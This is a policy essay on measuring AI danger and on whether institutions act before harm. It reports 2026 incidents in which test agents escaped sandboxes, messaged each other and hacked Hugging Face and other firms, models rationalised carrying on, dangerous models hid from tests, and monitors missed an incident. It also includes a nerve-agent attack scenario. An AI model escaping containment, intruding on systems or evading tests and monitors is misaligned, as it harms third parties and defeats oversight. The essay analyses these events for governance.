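In one example, a terrorist uses a model's help to choose a nerve agent, makes it in somebody else's laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, which carry 5,000 people before the system shuts down. If this were the only scenario of its type, and the underwriters gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, it would add $50 million a year to the expected loss. An analyst with a one-in-four chance of thinking of the attack unaided would miss three-quarters of that on average, or $37.5 million.

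The team would stop when another story probably wouldn't be worth producing. The stories can also help prevent harm, because identifying the decisive step suggests where to intervene. In the subway example, security agencies could watch for suspicious requests to AI models and check laboratories for the necessary materials.

Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters to guard against false alarms. A gripping story can make an event seem likely, and an underwriter who had no part in writing it may be less easily swayed. Their model also averages over stories of the same type, so one exaggerated estimate matters less as stories accumulate. If a story overstates the yearly loss by $10 billion, the average rises by $2 billion with five stories but by only $200 million with 50. The same averaging would also dilute a correct warning.

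A more serious limit for harm with no clear ceiling is that the method assumes the average loss from each type of disaster is finite, which Weitzman's theorem calls into question. Also, nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never happened. And a misaligned AI system that had read the published stories might choose a way of causing harm that wasn't in any of them, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some stories private.

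### What terrorism insurance shows

American insurers already estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the government copy the exercise for AI. The exercise is part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers do. A contractor combines their answers so that the Treasury sees only anonymous totals.

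The scenarios are specific. One specified a car bomb containing radioactive caesium on a particular street corner in Atlanta, along with the wind speed and direction. In the 2026 version, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Modelled losses from an attack on nuclear power plants came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap even if it cost ten times as much.

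One objection is that an AI disaster, unlike a car bomb in Atlanta, could spread around the world and set off others. Carpenter and colleagues reply that much of the damage would still be of kinds that insurers understand. That is a good answer for a blackout or a cyberattack, since a hospital without power loses about as much whether a storm or an AI agent cut the line. But it doesn't work well for a system that escapes human control, because insurers know no more than anyone else about how that would end. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001 but now has a thriving insurance market.

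But the terrorism exercise mainly estimates how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, so it is a precedent for the easier half of dark speculation. A rule that scales with risk also needs the probability, and the underwriters would have no more data on that than the experts in the Delphi study.

The government would also have to change its questions and ask insurers about total damage, because many corporate policies now exclude AI-related damage. An insurer asked only about its own claims could truthfully report a small loss from a disaster that ruined its customers.

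### False alarms and missed dangers

All four measures can flag something harmless or miss something dangerous. How accurate a measure has to be depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm.

If holding back a harmless model costs $5 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion, releasing a model is sensible only if its chance of being dangerous is below about 0.5%. A model that passes the earlier test, which catches 80% of dangerous models, still has a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, so its developer should hold it back whether it passes or fails. To justify a release, the test would have to catch about 96% of dangerous models. If releasing a dangerous model cost $10 trillion, the test would have to catch 99.6%.

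So the larger the possible loss, the more accurate a test must be before anyone can rely on a pass. If the loss had no limit, no imperfect test would be good enough. But a model that fails this test has a 64% chance of being dangerous, so a fail is a good reason to tighten safeguards even though a pass would be a poor reason to relax them.

Small errors matter even more if danger appears suddenly. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes a simple mathematical model in which a system stays safe until some quantity passes a critical value, then jumps to a dangerous state. Near that value, a tiny change can cause a very large loss. This result assumes that the loss is enormous as soon as the system passes that value. In Perrier's main example, however, the system moves away from safety with the square root of the overshoot, so a very small overshoot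 does only limited damage. Nobody has found such a quantity for AI, but the possibility that one exists is a reason to leave a wide safety margin.

### Whether combining measures helps

Two tests are better than one if they fail for different reasons. In the table, a model passes only if no test flags it, and each test is as accurate as the one above.

| | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
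|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Two independent tests | 96% | 10% | 0.5% |
| One test, half of dangerous models hide | 40% | 5% | 6.6% |
| Two tests, half of dangerous models hide | 48% | 10% | 6.0% |

If the tests' errors are independent, the second test brings the remaining risk just below the level at which release makes sense. But if half of the dangerous models can recognise any test, adding another reduces the risk very little.

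Compute is a useful measure alongside tests because a model's behaviour can't obscure how much compute its developer used. Expert judgement adds less than it seems to, since experts base much of it on the same test results. Scenarios that identify the step at which an attacker needs AI help testers decide which ability to look for.

The way a law combines measures also affects how many dangerous models it covers. Suppose safeguards apply only to models that exceed a compute threshold and then fail a test. If 90% of dangerous models exceed the threshold and the test catches 80% of those, the law covers only 72% of them. Allowing either measure to trigger closer scrutiny would catch more dangerous models but also raise more false alarms. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly does this.

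On present evidence, people can measure danger well enough to decide which models to examine closely, but not well enough to show that a very capable model is safe. A rule that scales with risk can still work if doubt about a model's safety leads to more safeguards, as it did when Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections. If somebody has to prove the danger first, the safeguards will often come too late.

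### Results that would settle the question

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. One team could build models with hidden dangerous abilities, train some of them to behave well during tests, and mix them with ordinary models. Another team would then try to find the dangerous ones without being told which they were. If the second team found 74 dangerous models without a miss, it could be 95% confident of catching at least 96% of models like these. Success would not be conclusive, because real dangerous models might be different. But frequent misses would be strong evidence that passing a test means little.

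Researchers could also check whether quick tests predict results outside the test. They would give novices the same laboratory tasks with help from several generations of models, then compare the novices' success with each model's score on written questions. If the two rose together, companies could rely on the quick tests instead of waiting months for a trial.

To judge whether compute is a useful measure of danger, regulators need training-compute figures and test results for the same models. If models from the same year with similar compute have similar dangerous abilities, a compute threshold is defensible as long as somebody keeps it up to date. If small models often match the largest ones, compute should decide little more than who has to file a report. California has an early chance to examine this, because its Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier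 model by January 1, 2027, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note.

The Delphi forecasts run until September 2030. The experts' averages imply that, without new safeguards, at least two of the 24 risks should be expected to cause a catastrophe by then. If none did, that would be only weak evidence against the experts' estimates, because the risks overlap and people may add safeguards. Shorter-term forecasts, such as forecasts of next year's losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks, would show much sooner whether to give the experts' estimates any weight.

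A few groups of underwriters could test the scenario method by pricing the same scenario independently. If their probabilities fell within a factor of two or three, a government could reasonably use them to set fees or safeguards. If they ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the expected loss would vary 10,000-fold depending on which group the government asked. In that case, the government should keep the scenarios for planning and ignore the expected-loss totals.

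## Do institutions act before harm or only after it?

Measuring danger helps only if somebody acts on it. Supporters of rules that tighten with risk expect companies and governments to act when a model crosses a threshold. Others doubt that governments will do much before a disaster.

### The argument that serious rules need a crisis

In March 2026, Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026). The paper argues that international talks on AI have failed because the main countries have little reason to cooperate, not because they lack foresight. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and smaller countries worry about losing access to the technology.

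A crisis could change this by making inaction more damaging than cooperation. Leaders would have to decide quickly, and opponents would find it harder to block them. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* presents a similar choice, either to change the incentives of companies and states or to wait for a crisis.

In at least two earlier cases, governments adopted stronger safeguards only after a disaster. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, they agreed to binding nuclear safety conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. After the 2007–08 financial crisis, they created the Financial Stability Board and made banks hold more capital. Regulators also began scoring the world's most important banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold now automatically faces closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. Supporters of adaptive AI laws want a very similar system.

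Wilkinson and colleagues neither hope for a crisis nor think one would be enough. The response to the 2008 financial crisis worked partly because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 already existed. The response to the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, went less smoothly. Some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time.

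They therefore want governments to draft treaties in advance, give AI safety institutes formal emergency powers, and develop ways to shut models down. Chatham House suggests leaving the hardest questions, including enforcement, until countries are ready to approve a treaty. This would make drafting easier, but countries might then have to negotiate enforcement during an emergency.

The argument does not hold for every kind of rule. California and the EU both passed laws on frontier AI before the break-ins of 2026, and biologists paused their first recombinant DNA experiments before anyone was hurt. But the AI laws mostly require disclosure and risk assessment, and Wilkinson and colleagues are mainly concerned with binding international rules, which do not exist for AI.

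Their claim is also hard to disprove. If an incident leads to no new rules, a supporter can always reply that it was too small to count as a crisis. A fair test would need to define beforehand how large a crisis has to be.

### The first crisis may be too large

A crisis is useful only if it is big enough to frighten governments into acting and small enough to survive. The chance of such a crisis depends on how much harm it takes to make governments act.

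Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the probability of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to x^−a. If governments act only after a loss of at least T, the chance that the first such loss also exceeds a larger amount C is (T/C)^a. In the table, C is $10 trillion, an illustrative level of loss from which society could not recover.

| Loss needed before governments act | Chance that it exceeds $10 trillion if a = 0.8 | Chance that it exceeds $10 trillion if a = 1.2 |
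|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.06% | 0.002% |
| $100 billion | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| $1 trillion | 16% | 6% |

Governments can learn from incidents fairly safely if they respond to billion-dollar losses, but waiting for a trillion-dollar loss would be reckless. Like Weil's punitive damages, this reasoning depends on small disasters usually coming first. If they don't, the figures are too low.

### The break-ins of 2026

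In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models it didn't plan to release. Many of the agents running on them were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI, agents had begun leaving messages for one another by May 12, and one reached the internet on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related system failure on July 5 did not know how significant it was. They closed the gaps they knew about and testing resumed, but by July 8 the agents were online again.

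The agents were taking a very difficult cybersecurity test, and some of its problems may have had no solution. They searched other organisations' systems for answers, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to the legal complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI found that none of this improved their test scores.

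Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19. The company linked its agents to the attack on July 20 and told the public on July 21, 56 days after an agent had first reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that a day earlier OpenAI had described a separate incident, in which it paused an unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

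The announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

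In August it found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

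### The first explanation may be wrong

OpenAI called its incident a "warning shot", meaning a limited incident that shows that a much larger one is possible. But people have to work out what a warning shot is a warning of, and in 2026 they found this difficult.

On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' goals or judgement. The models had said they believed their targets were simulated, and the company largely accepted this. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran parts of the most worrying case with clearer signs that the target was real. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been reckless.

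A law written in August, based on the first explanation, would have required better-sealed test environments. That would have been useful, and Anthropic still thinks sealed environments would have prevented the incidents. But the law would not have addressed how the models behaved, which matters more once models work outside a test.

State officials also disagreed with OpenAI about basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, issued for a coalition of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the main model was internal only. If so, a law that covered only releases would not have applied to it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face,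 whereas OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it.

These are good reasons to investigate before writing permanent rules. But Wilkinson and colleagues warn that after a crisis, the chance to act disappears as people's attention moves on. Anthropic took about seven weeks to replace its first explanation, and its investigation was still incomplete. A rule with a sunset clause would be one way to act in time without making a mistake permanent.

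### How companies and governments responded

The main responses relied on duties already in force, older powers that officials applied to AI, and new measures adopted after the break-ins.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after OpenAI's announcement | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Anthropic stops all its cybersecurity tests | 2 | New, voluntary |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its findings and describes new safeguards | 36 | New, voluntary |
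| September 29 | AI companies sign the White House Accord | 70 | New, voluntary |
| September 30 | California subpoenas OpenAI | 71 | Older power |
| Mid-October | US Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI | About 85 | Older power |
| By mid-October | European Commission reportedly questions both companies | About 85 | Duty already in force |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 118 | Older power |
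| December 3 | White House announces deadlines for auditors and safety teams | 135 | New, voluntary |
| December 4 | European Commission reportedly plans formal investigations | 136 | Duty already in force |

The companies acted first. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training runs and tightened its test environments. No law required these particular steps. Anthropic also acted after the break-ins, delaying its next training run in November.

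California's suit uses the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which cover all sorts of businesses. The Attorney General argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida had already sued under similar laws on June 1, before the Hugging Face attack.

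Older laws can be used immediately, but their penalties were not designed for AI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

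The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices to investigate AI safety. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the inquiry began in the summer and that the FTC asked for documents about safety incidents, among other things. Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

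The European Commission could rely on a law written for AI. Its powers to evaluate models and fine their developers took effect on August 2, 12 days after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that the Commission asked both companies how they test and contain their models. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts this kind of testing as research. If they are right, Europe's main AI law does not cover the stage at which the agents escaped.

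The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the most prominent new measure. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments and explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

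The table includes no new binding laws. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The break-ins led to voluntary promises and a lot of legal activity, but if they counted as a crisis, the crisis argument would predict much more. The break-ins also fail one of Wilkinson and colleagues' tests for lasting international rules, because they did not hurt all the major powers in the same way.

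In one case, the US government acted before a public disaster, making Anthropic withdraw two models in June. But because there was no published standard, the case is little evidence that a threshold set in advance would work.

### Where the earlier rules helped

Europe's AI Act let the Commission question the companies and threaten fines without waiting for new legislation. But the Act's reporting rules can't have sped up OpenAI's announcement much. The EU's code of practice gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI went public one day after it linked its agents to the attack.

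A report would have been far more valuable in late May, when OpenAI staff first saw agents getting online, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost every category of serious incident in the AI Act requires harm to have occurred already. The paper interprets California's SB 53 similarly, finding that the only incident a developer must report without confirmed harm is one in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls.

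This reading may be too narrow, and a court could disagree, but it fits what happened in California. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these. The state obtained the larger figure through an investigation under its older powers.

Disclosure also led another developer to check its own tests, a benefit that the reporting laws barely mention. Anthropic looked for escapes only after OpenAI had announced one, and then found incidents going back to January. If OpenAI had reported its first escape in May, other developers might have checked their tests before the summer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaving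 agents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

Some definitions of an AI incident are too vague to apply quickly. The EU's definition includes any breach of legal duties meant to protect fundamental rights, and an engineer can't work out which duties those are during an emergency. Gomez and colleagues note that European financial rules offer a better model. Those rules use measures such as whether a computer failure affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs over €100,000. A developer could check comparable figures for an AI incident within hours.

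### When one country should warn others

An escaped agent can attack computers in any country, so other governments may need to know about the escape before the developer has finished investigating it. The United States and China took steps in September towards a hotline for AI incidents, but both sides need to agree on when to use it.

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria, which officials would apply in order:

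1. AI was one of the causes.
2. Existing rules don't exclude the incident, as they might exclude military uses.
3. The AI helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone took a model's weights, or the developer lost control.
4. The incident shares a cause with other recent ones, in which case officials assess them together.
5. It caused a recognised type of harm, and the harm falls in the top two of five levels of severity.
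6. Containing it requires international coordination.
7. It caused permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness other developers or countries may share.

Officials can escalate the incident, which means that countries need to coordinate a response, or send an alert so that others can prepare. Otherwise they discard it.

An incident that meets the third criterion escalates immediately, even if nobody has confirmed any harm. Gomez and colleagues argue that this is justified when all three of these conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no one can see both the danger and the resulting harm. For example, an AI company might discover that a model has told someone how to make a nerve agent. The company can see the conversation but not what the person does next. Hospitals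 would see the victims, but only after an attack. Similarly, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even one case of smallpox.

The researchers tested the criteria on ten incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at each point and what result it would have led to. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see whether the result changed. Five incidents resulted in escalation, two in alerts and three in discards.

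The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as state-backed hackers' use of Claude for espionage. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up from many small events. At the peak of one incident, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. Officials assessing each image separately would not have escalated any of them, so the result depended on the fourth criterion. Even then, the researchers found that the harm didn't reach the fourth level of severity in any single category, but they still escalated the case. That decision required more judgement than the numbered criteria suggest.

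Police in India disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but the incident was discarded under the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Early evidence about a weapons plot will often leave AI's role unclear, and if officials wait for confirmation, the immediate trigger for weapons loses much of its value.

The test can't show how accurate the criteria are, because there was no agreed list of which incidents should have escalated. The researchers chose and judged the ten cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different results.

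Among the break-ins that followed, the attack on Hugging Face would clearly have met the third criterion, since OpenAI had lost control of its agents. But most of the other 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted would presumably have met it too. If five developers each had 80, foreign governments would receive 400 urgent warnings and would soon stop treating them as urgent. The criterion needs to be narrower, perhaps covering only agents that reach a system outside the company. Smaller escapes could lead to alerts instead.

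Even a good definition would not have helped in late May, because the staff who saw the problem did not understand its importance. Gomez and Machado stress in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that a trigger works only if the person responsible for it has the necessary data. For most AI incidents, the developer sees the danger first and has the least reason to tell anyone.

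### Whether regulators could act in time

Public bodies have far less money than the companies they oversee. Wilkinson and colleagues put private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion. The June draft bill implied roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, about a thousandth of that. A regulator doesn't need to match the industry's investment, but it has to compete for the same engineers.

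Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how much work an inspector might face. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity and picked out 9.2 million for closer review. At one transcript a minute, one person would need about 77 years of full-time work to check them all. A team of 250 could finish in about 16 weeks, but a minute per transcript is far too optimistic, since the runs in the four incidents each lasted 10 to 34 hours.

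In practice, AI has to do most of the reading, as it did for Anthropic, and its mistakes are another weakness. When Anthropic tested new AI monitors on the old incidents, they missed the most worrying one because the model's written reasoning led them to treat its targets as simulated. Other monitors, which can block a model while it works, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A regulator would need enough expertise to know which type a company was using.

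Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. California's Attorney General had a subpoena but, according to the complaint, received mainly published material and redacted messages. If that description is accurate, which OpenAI may dispute, a non-profit with a company's consent can learn more than a state with legal powers. But the non-profit's access lasts only as long as the company agrees to it, which is a good argument for writing inspection rights into law.

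Speed is the hardest problem. The agents found usable Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and had broad control of several of its systems by July 12. California issued its subpoena 80 days later. Even the 24-hour deadline that some state laws set for emergencies would have taken up half of those two days, and the 24 hours would not have started until somebody noticed.

Regulators cannot respond to an attack like that while it is happening, but they can require companies to prepare, by checking beforehand that monitors work, that someone is responsible for responding to their alerts, and that tests stop automatically when an agent escapes. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, so a rapid halt is feasible, though it would have been more useful in January.

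### Evidence that would settle the question

The clearest evidence of early action would be a case in which a model crossed a threshold set in advance and an institution responded with a burdensome safeguard before any incident. Anthropic came close in November, when it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research and then delayed a training run. But its policy did not require the delay, and the break-ins had already happened.

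A case of enforcement would be more convincing. For example, the EU's AI Office could find that an unreleased model was too dangerous for its safeguards and make the developer improve them. Or an auditor hired under the White House Accord could report a serious weakness, and the company could hold back the model until the weakness was fixed. Either case would be stronger evidence if the company had objected, because it would show that the rule could change the company's decision.

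The record will always somewhat understate early action, because a safeguard that prevents an attack is much less visible than an attack that happens. Regulators could correct for this by publishing three dates for each frontier model: when it crossed a threshold, when the required safeguards were working, and when it first caused a reportable incident. If the safeguards usually came before the incident, institutions would be acting before harm. The sceptics would be right if the safeguards usually came afterwards, or if the thresholds kept moving as models approached them.

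The crisis argument also needs a test. Its supporters could say now how large an incident they expect would lead to binding rules, and how soon. If an AI attack caused $10 billion of damage and governments had still only collected voluntary promises a year later, waiting for a crisis would look like a poor plan even on its own terms.
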